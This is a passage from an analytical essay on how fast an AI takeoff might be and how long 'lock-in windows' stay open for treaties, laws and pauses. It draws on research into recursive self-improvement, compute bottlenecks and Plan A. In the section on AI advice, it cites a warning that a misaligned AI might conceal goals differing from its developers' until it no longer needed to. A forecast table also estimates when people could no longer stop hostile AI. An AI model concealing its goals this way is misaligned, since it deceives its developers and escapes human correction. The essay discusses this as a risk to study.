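Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win. In Forethought's example, the United States and China agree to share power no matter who reaches superintelligence first. For a country with a 20% chance of controlling everything, a guaranteed 20% share is worth more than the gamble, even though both give it 20% on average. The first fifth of the world's resources might secure its independence and make its people rich, while the last fifth would add much less.

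Suppose each country values a share of the world at the square root of that share, and the weaker country has a 20% chance of winning everything. That chance is worth 0.2 to it, while a guaranteed 20% is worth about 0.45. It would accept any guaranteed share above 4%, since the square root of 0.04 is 0.2. Its rival has an 80% chance of winning and would accept any guaranteed share above 64%, so the two can agree on any split that gives the weaker country between 4% and 36%.

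The room for agreement shrinks as the likely winner becomes clearer:

| Weaker country's chance of winning | Least it would accept | Most its rival would give |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 75% |
| 20% | 4% | 36% |
| 5% | 0.25% | 10% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 2% |

The rival is no longer willing to give up 20% once the weaker country's chance falls below about 11%, so the window for that bargain closes while the race is still uncertain. A country with no serious chance of building superintelligence has almost nothing to offer, and most countries may already be in this position.

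Overconfidence could also prevent a deal. If each country put its own chance of winning at 75%, each would demand a share of at least 56%, and no split could satisfy both. A leader who wanted total victory for its own sake might refuse a deal at any odds.

The winner would also have to keep its promise. AI systems that enforce treaties could help, but they may arrive only after one side has pulled ahead and lost interest in sharing. Countries that want to bargain early may have to rely on ordinary treaties, which are easier to break.

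Forethought applies the same reasoning within a country. Almost everyone in the United States might now agree that no small group should be able to take complete control of the government. Once it becomes clearer who could gain that power through AI, those people will have a strong reason to oppose new limits on it.

### How much speed still matters

Takeoff speed cannot change the length of a window that closes before takeoff begins. The last election before takeoff, for example, is the same opportunity whether takeoff then lasts a week or a decade. Speed matters for windows still open when takeoff begins, because it determines how much of the work can wait until then.

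Suppose a window closes when takeoff ends, and that training officials takes one year, changing who holds office takes four and negotiating a treaty takes eight. These are round numbers for illustration. The latest time to start each task is then:

| Task | Takeoff lasts 6 months | Takeoff lasts 3 years | Takeoff lasts 12 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training officials (1 year) | 6 months before takeoff | 2 years into takeoff | 11 years into takeoff |
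| Changing who holds office (4 years) | 3½ years before | 1 year before | 8 years into takeoff |
| Negotiating a treaty (8 years) | 7½ years before | 5 years before | 4 years into takeoff |

A government that waited for clear signs of takeoff could still complete all three tasks in a twelve-year takeoff. In a three-year takeoff, it could only train its officials, and in a six-month takeoff, it could complete none of the three.

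Among fast takeoffs, however, differences in speed hardly matter. Shortening takeoff from six months to one day brings each deadline forward by less than six months. The start date matters much more, because forecasts for AGI differ by a decade or more, and a ten-year delay would give people ten more years for every task in the table. Someone planning a treaty should therefore care more about whether AGI arrives in 2032 or 2042 than about whether takeoff lasts a weekend or a year.

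People can work early only on problems they can foresee. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that if a century of progress had arrived between 1925 and 1935, many of the main challenges would have surprised even people who tried hard to predict them. Nobody in 1925 could have drafted useful rules for nuclear weapons, because physicists had not yet discovered fission. A slow takeoff would give people more time to deal with problems they discovered only after takeoff began.

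### Acting without knowing the speed

Cotton-Barratt and Ord advise steering towards a slow takeoff while doing today's safety research for a fast one. The two are compatible, much as a household can try to prevent fires and also buy an extinguisher.

Work done today counts for more if few others will have time to add to it. Suppose researchers do 100 units of work before takeoff, and a slow takeoff would raise the total to 20,000. Nobody knows how much work the problem requires, so each doubling of the total might add roughly the same chance of success. One extra unit today would then help 200 times as much in a fast takeoff as in a slow one. Even if a fast takeoff had only a 10% chance, a unit useful only in that case would be worth about 22 times as much as one useful only in a slow takeoff.

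This calculation treats the probability of a fast takeoff as fixed. That is reasonable for most technical research, but Cotton-Barratt and Ord warn against choosing a broader strategy this way, because strategy can affect the speed of takeoff. A government that assumed takeoff would be fast might race to win it and so make a fast takeoff more likely. Researchers could accidentally have a similar effect by drawing attention to how powerful self-improving AI might be, which may encourage somebody to build it.

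Their reason for concentrating on the fast case does not apply to every early window. In a slow takeoff, thousands of new researchers could make up for safety work that nobody had done beforehand, but a country that was certain of winning would not give up a fifth of the world even if thousands of new diplomats tried to persuade it. Bargains over power are therefore worth attempting early whether takeoff is likely to be fast or slow.

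## How fast and how smooth takeoff looks on present evidence

AI companies now use AI to do much of their own research. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, report that AI wrote a few per cent of Anthropic's approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. Between March and August 2026, the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% to 26%. These figures measure AI's share of the work but not how much it speeds up research, since a team that gets its code instantly may still wait weeks for an experiment to finish.

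A fast takeoff is much more likely if AI's help with AI research becomes strong enough for AI progress to keep accelerating by itself. Present evidence suggests that this help is not yet strong enough but is getting stronger.

### When acceleration would sustain itself

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, set out the condition for self-sustaining acceleration. Better AI models help researchers find better algorithms, and better algorithms produce better models. If staff and computing power stay the same, this loop speeds up only if the product of three responses is greater than one:

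return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of AI capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1

Algorithmic efficiency doubles when developers need half as much computing power to train a model of the same ability. The return to research is the growth in this efficiency divided by the growth in research effort. AI's effect on the pace of progress depends on this return, on how much research effort a more capable model adds, and on how much more capable a model becomes when efficiency rises. If the product of these three factors is below one, AI still helps researchers, but progress slows unless people add more staff or chips.

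Cunningham and colleagues estimate the return to research at 1, because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI into one score. Two successive Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, are one point apart. On past trends, raising a model's score by one point takes about a 15% gain in efficiency. Acceleration therefore sustains itself if one more point makes research at least 15% more productive. With a smaller gain, each point takes longer to achieve than the last.

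The closest thing to a measurement is a 2026 survey in which Anthropic's engineers said AI had made them about four times as productive. Anthropic's models had gained about 16 points since February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. An average of 15% would have required a roughly tenfold gain.

Even 9% is probably too high, because people tend to overstate how much AI helps them and engineering is only part of research. The evaluation group METR surveyed a wider group of technical workers, who reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. A doubling over the same 16 points would be only 4% per point.

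However, the average could understate the recent gain. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, the recent gain would be 19% per point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the response is probably rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

The threshold is also uncertain, because published estimates of growth in algorithmic efficiency range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. If efficiency grew tenfold while research effort tripled, the return to research would be about 2 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, so a 9% gain would already exceed it. If efficiency grew only 2.5-fold, the threshold would be about 18%. The calibration is therefore modest evidence that self-sustaining acceleration has not begun, but it gives little reason to think such acceleration is far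 away.

### How fast a software explosion might go

Chan and colleagues estimate what would happen after AI took over all AI research. In their model, progress comes from software alone, and neither computing power nor data limits it. The result depends on *r*, which is roughly the number of times software quality doubles when research effort doubles. If *r* is above 1, progress accelerates, because better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers.

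Central estimates of *r* from three areas of AI research are between 1.2 and 1.9. Software improvements currently double training efficiency about every 4.5 months. Chan and colleagues calculate that, starting from that pace, each doubling would take about 76% as long as the one before. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as today.

If each lock-in threshold is ten times the last, as in the earlier calculation, the first window in this model lasts about 11 months, the second about five and the third about two. A government that needs a year to act would miss the first window even if it started on the day AI took over the research.

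The acceleration could be much weaker than this. Two of the three estimates of *r* have 90% ranges that include values below 1, and at those values progress would slow down. The estimates also come from years when computing power was growing quickly, so some of the gains counted as researchers' work may have depended on more chips. The 17-month figure also assumes that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of discovery. Economists usually assume the rate less than doubles, because researchers duplicate each other's work. If the rate exactly doubled and *r* stayed the same, a tenfold speed-up would take nearly two years.

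But the model may also leave out an important source of speed, improvements in the AIs' intelligence. Ord points out that many such models include only efficiency gains, so the AI workforce grows but never gets smarter. Developers could use their AI researchers to pursue both, so Ord treats these models as something of a lower bound on the speed of takeoff.

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) allow for uncertainty about several of these quantities at once. They guess that full automation of AI research has about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten years into one. A window that would last eight months at today's pace would last less than three months in the first case and less than one month in the second.

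### Whether computing power would hold it back

Full automation would make AI researchers plentiful. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about ten trillion tokens a day (tokens are the fragments of text that models read and write). In one set of research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens on work that would take a person up to a day. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, or anywhere from 2 million to 200 million allowing for error. These researchers would have to share a limited supply of chips for their experiments.

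Whether that would stop them depends on how easily extra thinking can replace extra experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using the choices of four companies (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages in those years. The more easily a company can replace researchers with computing, the more its computing per employee should have risen in response, with almost no rise if it needs the two in fixed proportions.

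In the first model, which counts raw computing power, a 1% rise in wages relative to the price of computing goes with a 2.6% rise in computing per employee. Any figure above 1 means researchers and computing can largely replace each other, so a software explosion is possible. The second model counts how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest AI models. These experiments become more expensive as the AI models grow. The estimate then falls to about zero, which means extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

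The data cannot show which model is right. There are only 27 observations, one per company per year, and Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing. They assumed it was always a third of the computing used for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for the same company and year, with 90% of research and development computing going to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Using the wrong ratio would not matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but if it changed over time, the second result could be badly wrong.

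Researchers already use small experiments to make some predictions about what will work in large models, and millions of AI researchers might learn to make better ones. But some methods help large models far more than small ones, so a small experiment could miss them. Companies could find out more about how far small experiments can be trusted by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing, although Cunningham and colleagues admit this would be expensive. It would cost less to ask managers how much more they would achieve with twice the staff or twice the chips.

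Some parts of AI development may also be much harder to speed up than others. Suppose training a model has two steps that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut that step's computing power to zero, training would become only twice as efficient. On the trends that Cunningham and colleagues use, doubling efficiency adds between four and five points on the capabilities index. They expect "growth spurts" of this kind, in which progress is fast until it reaches a step where AI helps less.

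There is some evidence for such limits. METR had AI agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Returns on spending diminished much more slowly for human contributors. The agents may have lacked the judgment to find harder improvements, in which case better models would get further.

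Training time could also be a limit, since large runs can take three months or more. If they still took three months once software progress was ten times as fast, each new model would incorporate 30 months of progress at today's pace. That is about a hundredfold improvement, enough to cross two of the tenfold thresholds in a single release. Slow training would therefore make takeoff less smooth without necessarily making it much slower. Developers could reduce these jumps by improving already trained models instead of starting again, but nobody knows how much improvement that allows.

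### Three loops that run at different speeds

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three types of intelligence explosion*, distinguish three feedback loops through which AI could speed up its own development. AI can write better AI software, design better chips, and help to build more chips by automating factories and the industries that supply them.

The software loop is the fastest, since a company can put an improved model to work almost immediately. A better chip design has to be manufactured before anyone can use it, and making many more chips requires building factories and power stations, which takes years. The slower loops could still become very fast eventually. For example, robots that build robot factories would speed up each round of construction.

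Takeoff might therefore come in bursts. Suppose software improves a thousandfold in 18 months, roughly as in Chan and colleagues' model, and then reaches a limit. Windows would shrink from 11 months to two as software improved. The world's AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, and if that became the only source of progress, the next window would last 23 months, the time needed to reach another tenfold threshold. People might take the slowdown as a sign that the danger had passed, even though the chip loops were starting to accelerate.

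The loops also reinforce each other. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models research in several industries, where advances in one help the others and higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, growth becomes infinite within six years when AI does all software research and only 5% of research elsewhere. Infinity marks the point where the model stops applying, as in Solomonoff's equations. The more useful finding is that a little automation outside software could be enough to keep growth accelerating. Tasks that are hard to automate do not change this result as long as automation spreads quickly enough, though there is little data on which tasks will be hard to automate.

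Politics could weaken the slower loops. Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Such cancellations would not stop a company from improving software on chips it already had.

The loops also differ in who gains power. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill expect a software explosion to concentrate power in one company or country, because it could happen inside a few data centres. An explosion that included chip production would involve many countries and industries. If software comes first, the shortest lock-in windows would open when the fewest people had a say in them.

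### What is speeding up

People who agree on a date for "superintelligence" can still disagree widely about what will happen in the physical world. In Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, Ajeya Cotra proposes measuring takeoff by progress in physical technology, such as batteries, materials, robots and spacecraft. Suppose that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers in these fields. The speed of takeoff is then the number of years of progress, at the old human pace, that the world makes in each calendar year.

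On the fast view, AI first improves itself for some months while physical technology hardly changes. It then produces centuries' worth of inventions in months, weeks or even days. On the slow view, AI cannot improve itself so quickly until it has also automated chip factories and the rest of its supply chain. Physical technology therefore starts to speed up earlier and more gradually, but still transforms the world within years. Many people who worry less about AI expect no takeoff, and think AI will make research modestly faster or merely stop it from slowing down.

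These views have different consequences for lock-in. If physical technology advances ten years in each calendar year, a six-month lead in AI amounts to about five years of weapons development. If it advances by centuries per year, the same lead could be decisive. The public would also have less warning if the fast view is right, because the world outside AI companies would look almost normal until shortly before it changed completely.

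For now, AI has changed AI companies much more than the rest of the economy. A quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that *Fortune* reported in December 2026. In a Gallup survey from the third quarter of 2026, 16% of American employees said they used it at work every day. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by only 1.4% over the next three.

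This gap fits the argument in *AI as Normal Technology* that adoption is slow, but it is weak evidence against a fast takeoff, because a software explosion would begin inside AI companies and adoption elsewhere could stay low throughout. The figures are better evidence about the windows that depend on adoption, since low use helps keep those open.

AI may also advance much faster in some fields than in others. It learns fastest where a computer can check its answers, and many improvements to AI itself are easy to check this way. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think that a self-sustaining acceleration is more likely in the near term in "narrow" capabilities than in the "broad" ones that most of the economy needs.

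A narrow acceleration could still close important windows. An AI far better than people at programming and hacking, but poor at running a business, might give its owner control of other countries' computer networks. The windows for deciding who owns space or how to design new kinds of minds might stay open much longer. A narrow system might also discover a better way of learning, which would quickly make it broad.

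### Whether progress has been smooth

Chan and colleagues describe the progress of the last few years as "rapid but largely steady". One of the clearest trends is in the length of tasks that AI can complete, which METR measures by how long the tasks take human experts. This length doubled about every seven months at first, and has doubled about every three months since 2024. Annual growth has therefore risen from about threefold to about sixteenfold, a large acceleration but not a sudden jump. If the recent trend continues, by the middle of 2028 AI will complete projects that take people several months.

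Progress in particular skills has been less even. In April 2026, Anthropic limited access to its model Claude Mythos Preview because it was so much better at hacking than earlier models. That June, a review by the research group Epoch AI, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, found that the model was about seven months ahead of the previous trend in exploiting software flaws. The practical gain in finding flaws was less clear.

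The same model improved less as a researcher. According to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite, Mythos Preview made better decisions about AI research than human researchers did 64% of the time, compared with 50% for the Claude models of 2025. A jump in one skill does not necessarily mean a jump in the skills that drive takeoff.

A jump equal to seven months of progress is far too small for AI Impacts to count as a discontinuity. But at thirtyfold annual growth, it would use up most of an eight-month window, perhaps before anyone outside the company knew about it.

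The way companies use AI can also change faster than the models do. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. This change matters a great deal for how much AI contributes to its own development, but outsiders who followed only test scores would have missed it.

Steady progress so far is only limited evidence about takeoff, because most of that progress happened while people did most of the research and companies kept buying more chips. It counts against the idea that AI usually advances through rare, enormous discoveries, but it can't show what will happen once AI does the research.

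### What forecasters expect

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel moved sharply towards the fast view in November 2026. Earlier that year, Patel had expected superintelligence to take at least most of a decade, but in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel predicted that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. On the new forecast, AI might go from matching the best AI researchers to matching the best experts in every field in about two years. If that time were split equally among four windows, each would last six months.

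The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In a debate that Patel published later that month, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. A date that late would give governments more time to prepare, however long takeoff lasted, but a 20% chance of an explosion before 2029 is too high for them to safely rely on that extra time.

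Forecasts of acceleration itself are scarcer. In August 2025, METR asked specialists and experienced forecasters whether growth in effective computing power, which combines computing power with better algorithms, would triple by 2029. The specialists' median probability was 20% and the forecasters' was 8%. Tripled growth would cut an eight-month window to less than three months. These answers are more than a year old, and AI has since taken over much more of the work at AI companies. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that AI would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. This is not a forecast of acceleration, because such an AI might not build its successor any faster than people could.

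Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* gives unusually detailed estimates of how long different parts of takeoff will last. It defines AGI as AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and puts its median arrival at 2034. The table shows how soon after that each development might follow:

| Development after AGI | 25% chance it takes less than | 50% chance it takes less than | 75% chance it takes less than |
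|---|---|---|---|
| AI surpasses top human geniuses in 90% of fields | 1 year | 4 years | 10 years |
| AI does half of knowledge-work jobs | 3 years | 10 years | No estimate |
| AI can advance technology by a century in one year | 2 years | 10 years | 50 years |
| People could no longer stop AI that wanted to eliminate them | 3 years | 10 years | 50 years |

On the median estimates, AI surpasses human geniuses six years before it does half of knowledge work. Lock-in windows that depend on what the best AI can do might then be short, while those that depend on ordinary workplaces might stay open for a decade. The estimates are personal judgments, and the essay calls the last row "hand-wavey". Even so, its ranges are more useful than its medians. For example, the forecaster expects it to take ten years for people to lose the ability to stop AI, but sees a one-in-four chance that it takes less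 than three.

The large expert survey with a median of 2047 for human-level AI suggests a much slower transition. According to Sarma and colleagues, its median for the full automation of labour was 2116. Taken literally, this gives people almost 70 years to decide how much work to hand over. But the estimate for full automation was 48 years earlier than in the previous year's survey, and changing the question's wording can shift answers by 10 to 15 years. Because the forecast is so unstable, it is weak evidence that lock-in windows will stay open for decades.

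## Whether people can act in the time available, or gain more

A lock-in window is useful only if it outlasts the response time, and past responses have taken anything from days to many years.

Forethought imagines a century of progress happening in ten years. At that pace, President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum during the Cuban Missile Crisis, and the Soviet officer Vasily Arkhipov has less than an hour to talk his captain out of launching a nuclear torpedo. The real crisis lasted 13 days. Many of Kennedy's advisers leaned towards an air strike at first, and the group settled on a naval blockade only after days of argument. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would have been "filled with far more risks".

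Building institutions takes much longer. The United Nations, the World Bank, NATO and the forerunner of the European Union took almost seven years to set up. If technology alone had moved ten times faster, almost seventy years' worth of invention would have happened before they were ready.

That version assumes that people cannot hurry at all, which is too pessimistic.

### How long responses take

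The European Union's AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in 2021, is an example of slow lawmaking. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the final law was published in July 2024 and will take full effect in 2028. The technology changed while lawmakers were working, so they had to add a chapter on general-purpose models such as OpenAI's GPTs. If capability grew thirtyfold a year, four lock-in windows would open and close in the three years lawmakers took to agree the text.

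Amending the law was quicker. The Commission proposed changes in November 2025, and the EU Council gave its final approval in June 2026 (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). But the changes simplified and postponed companies' duties and did not address new dangers. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls them more cosmetic than real and argues that Brussels only gave itself more time.

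Arms-control treaties also tend to take years. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain began negotiating a ban on nuclear tests in October 1958. They agreed on the final text in ten days in July 1963, after almost five years of talks had shown where they disagreed, and the treaty took effect that October. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, took 21 months from the first round of talks in 2009 to its entry into force. Its negotiators could reuse definitions and inspection methods from an earlier treaty.

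Emergency laws are the fastest to pass. In March 2020, Britain's Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act in six days, partly because officials had already drafted a bill for an influenza pandemic. But recognising the danger took far longer than legislating. The World Health Organization had learned of the outbreak 12 weeks before the Act became law.

The September 2026 White House accord on AI shows how quickly a government and companies can agree on voluntary measures. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, began thinking about the accord at a state dinner the week before it was signed. President Trump signed it on 29 September with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The companies promised to introduce internal controls, work with an independent external auditor and set up board committees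 to evaluate the auditors' reports, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026).

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines the companies agreed on at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review its compliance.

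The first standards are therefore due four months after the signing. No legislature had to vote, and the companies were already taking some of these steps. But the pledges are voluntary, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and its text leaves open turning the steps into law. Rugaber and colleagues quote Alex Pascal, who directs a research centre on the internet and society, as saying that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

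| Measure | Time to reach agreement | Time until the rules apply |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 3 years | 7 years for full effect |
| Nuclear test ban of 1963 | Almost 5 years | 5 years |
| New START | 11 months | 21 months |
| White House accord | About a week | 4 months for minimum standards |
| UK Coronavirus Act | 6 days | 6 days |

In the earlier calculation, a window lasts 25 months at threefold annual growth, 8 months at thirtyfold and 3 months at 10,000-fold. A treaty completed as quickly as New START would fit only the 25-month window. An agreement like the accord would fit the 8-month window but not the 3-month one. An emergency law would fit all three if people recognised the emergency soon enough. The fastest responses relied on earlier drafting, existing authority or a small number of parties, and governments can arrange some of these conditions in advance.

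### What AI advice can speed up

AI could do much of the work of responding, such as researching the problem, drafting rules and predicting objections. Suppose a 12-month response takes eight months of such work and four months of consultation and voting. If AI does its part ten times faster, the response takes just under five months, which is short enough for an 8-month window. Making AI ten times faster again saves only another three weeks. Because consultation and voting still take four months, the response would miss a 3-month window however fast the AI is.

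In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo makes a similar point about society as a whole. People would still think at their usual speed even if their AI assistants thought a hundred times faster, so Kokotajlo expects society to change at a speed between the two.

Some of the slow steps depend on rules that people could change. Britain held its 2024 general election six weeks after the prime minister called it, whereas American presidential elections come every four years whatever happens to AI. Ratification can be quick when politicians want it to be. For example, the US Senate approved the nuclear test ban treaty seven weeks after it was signed. Legislatures could also agree in advance on a faster procedure for AI emergencies, though a quick vote would give opponents less time to find mistakes.

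Trust is harder to speed up, because a country learns whether a rival keeps its promises partly by watching it for years. Inspection can replace some of this trust. The 1963 test ban treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, which each side could detect from a distance, but left out underground tests because the two sides could not agree on inspections. AI might help design better inspections, but somebody would still have to install the equipment and convince both governments that it worked.

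Governments also need to trust the AI that advises them. Kokotajlo warns that a misaligned AI might realise that its goals differ from its developers' and hide this until it no longer needed to. Officials could compare advice from several separately built systems, but this would use up some of the time the advice saved, and the systems might share the same fault. AI advice is therefore most useful where people can check it quickly, for example by testing a proposed inspection method on a real data centre.

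### A pause that people can renew

If people cannot respond fast enough, they could try to make the window longer. In Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia*, MacAskill suggests that the leading country first pause frontier AI development for just one month as an intelligence explosion begins. At the end of the month, its leaders might decide they need another, and then several more.

A month of reflection is easier to agree to than a decade, and the leading country might be able to wait a month on its own without losing its lead. Its leaders would also have far more information and better AI advice than anyone has today when deciding how long to wait. MacAskill hopes that each period of reflection would persuade people to allow another, which is the benign counterpart of lock-in escape velocity.

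Repeatedly renewing a short pause might not work, because the disadvantages of waiting grow. If the leading country is six months ahead and its rivals keep going, a six-month pause would use up its lead. Its companies would also lose money and press for the pause to end. Even with a 90% chance of renewal each month, the pause would have only a 31% chance of lasting a year. A short pause is therefore most useful as time to negotiate a longer one that rivals also join.

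MacAskill also imagines a worldwide constitutional convention with one month to decide matters like who owns space resources and what rights AI systems have. The convention could adopt a temporary constitution for a year and then renegotiate. One month would be extremely fast. The convention that wrote the US Constitution in 1787 took almost four months with delegates from only 12 states, and it took another nine months for enough states to ratify the result. AI could write drafts much more quickly, but delegates from every country would still have to understand them and win support for them at home.

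### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 and usually called Plan A, describes a much longer delay. The project presents it as a detailed scenario of what governments should do, not as a prediction.

In the scenario, Congress passes a modest transparency law in 2027, and AI dominates the 2028 presidential election. The new president then makes a deal with China, and from about 2030 both countries stop AI from rapidly improving itself. AI continues to advance more slowly until the mid-2030s, when it surpasses top human experts. Governments hold it at that level while researchers work on alignment, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

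The deal requires AI companies to publish their research, which lets outsiders check whether they are working safely and stops anyone from gaining a secret lead. Other companies and countries can then catch up, so no small group controls all the best AI. Each country regulates its own companies, and the others check that it does. Rodriguez and Cox report that the deal's proposers think this is feasible because about 99% of the relevant computing power is in large data centres that countries could declare. Monitoring equipment might add 0.1–1% to the cost of a new data centre.

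Thomas Larsen, who led the project, told Axios (*New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence*, 2026) that development would take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". A government that needs 12 months to act would have time for about ten responses instead of one. But the pace of change in people's lives would slow much less than AI development. Economic output would roughly double each year, which is tenfold growth in 40 months, and only 8% of Americans would have paid work by the mid-2030s. A legislature could respond to changes on that scale, but a treaty that took five years would arrive too late.

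Something like Plan A has an estimated 5–20% chance of happening. Even if it does, Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe.

Many critics doubt that governments would agree to Plan A. thezvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* collects their objections, including the journalist Timothy Lee's view that the scenario is implausible because superintelligence would not be close to all-powerful. If superintelligence is far away or much less powerful than the authors expect, the plan is hard to justify. One reader of the announcement thinks that a government frightened enough to make this deal would take over the AI companies instead.

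Kokotajlo has also changed his mind about the order of events. On a podcast from Lawfare, a legal affairs publication, he regretted that almost nothing important happens in the scenario before the deal with China. He now thinks domestic regulation would be easier to pass and would make an agreement with China more likely. Starting at home would also save time, since Congress could act while diplomats were still negotiating. He was encouraged by a petition, broadly supported by OpenAI and Anthropic, in which about 1,000 AI company employees asked for governments to have the power to slow AI down.

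Critics disagree about whether the plan settles too much or too little in advance. Séb Krier objects that it leaves little room for trial and error, which *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* firmly denies. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that the plan explains how countries would watch each other's computing but not how they would decide which uses to allow. In the comments, one of the plan's authors accepts that countries would have to handle these questions case by case, but argues that this would still be a significant improvement.

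Without an agreed procedure for making decisions, the United States and China could use up much of the time the plan gains. If each decision took six months to negotiate, they could make only 20 in a decade, and each dispute would be another chance for the deal to collapse. They could reduce this risk by agreeing beforehand on who decides and what happens if they disagree.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objects for a different reason, which is that people working with AI on alignment would probably reach the wrong answers and go ahead anyway. But he thinks Plan A might produce enough evidence of danger to persuade world leaders to shut down the development of superintelligence altogether.

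### How a pause can backfire

A pause stops some kinds of progress but may let others continue. Suppose governments freeze AI capability on the day it reaches the first threshold, while companies keep installing chips. If global AI computing capacity grows 3.3-fold a year, it is 11 times as large after two years. When the pause ends, a developer can use the added capacity to cross the second threshold almost immediately. The pause is still better than no pause if progress would otherwise have been thirtyfold a year, because the first window lasts 24 months instead of 8.

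The result is worse if algorithmic improvements also accumulate during the pause. If researchers triple algorithmic efficiency each year but are not allowed to use the improvements, capability can jump about a hundredfold when the pause ends. It then crosses the second and third thresholds almost together, and the window between them disappears. A pause therefore lengthens the window that is open when it begins, but may shorten later ones.

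Davidson thinks Plan A has this problem. In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, he calculates that computing power would grow about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. The explosion would therefore be 25 times faster than without the deal if the deal collapsed in 2033, and about 600 times faster if it collapsed in 2040. A window that would have lasted three months would last less than four days after a collapse in 2033 and less than four hours after one in 2040.

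The plan would make the build-up reversible. American data centres would be in places where China could destroy them, such as Mongolia, and Chinese ones would be where the United States could destroy them, such as Canada. If either side broke the deal, the other would destroy the violator's data centres, and the world would return to roughly where it was before the build-up.

Davidson doubts that leaders would go through with this. The fear of retaliation that makes nuclear deterrence work might also stop China from destroying American data centres, since the United States would then destroy China's. The countries would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the economy. Otherwise, the side that broke the deal could quickly rebuild. If a government hesitated for a few days, it might be too late.

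Davidson suggests freezing chip and data centre construction and letting software improve slowly instead. This would leave less unused computing power if the deal failed. But software is easier to steal or develop in secret, and AI that improves through better software may be harder to understand than AI that improves through more computing power. Davidson is unsure which approach is safer, but he leans towards letting software improve first because countries could later decide to build more data centres but would be very reluctant to destroy valuable ones.

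This criticism is strongest if a pause collapses. If countries end it deliberately, they can release the unused computing power in stages. For example, they could limit each new model to twice as much as the last and require a wait of several months between models. That would turn one large jump back into several smaller steps.

### Starting earlier so that takeoff runs slower

If waiting lets unused computing power accumulate, an earlier takeoff might be slower. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made this argument in 2023, and *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* gives a fuller version. At the time, a handful of Western companies led the field and most of them took AI risk seriously, so they might have found it easier to coordinate than a larger group would later. There also seemed to be less unused computing power than there would be later.

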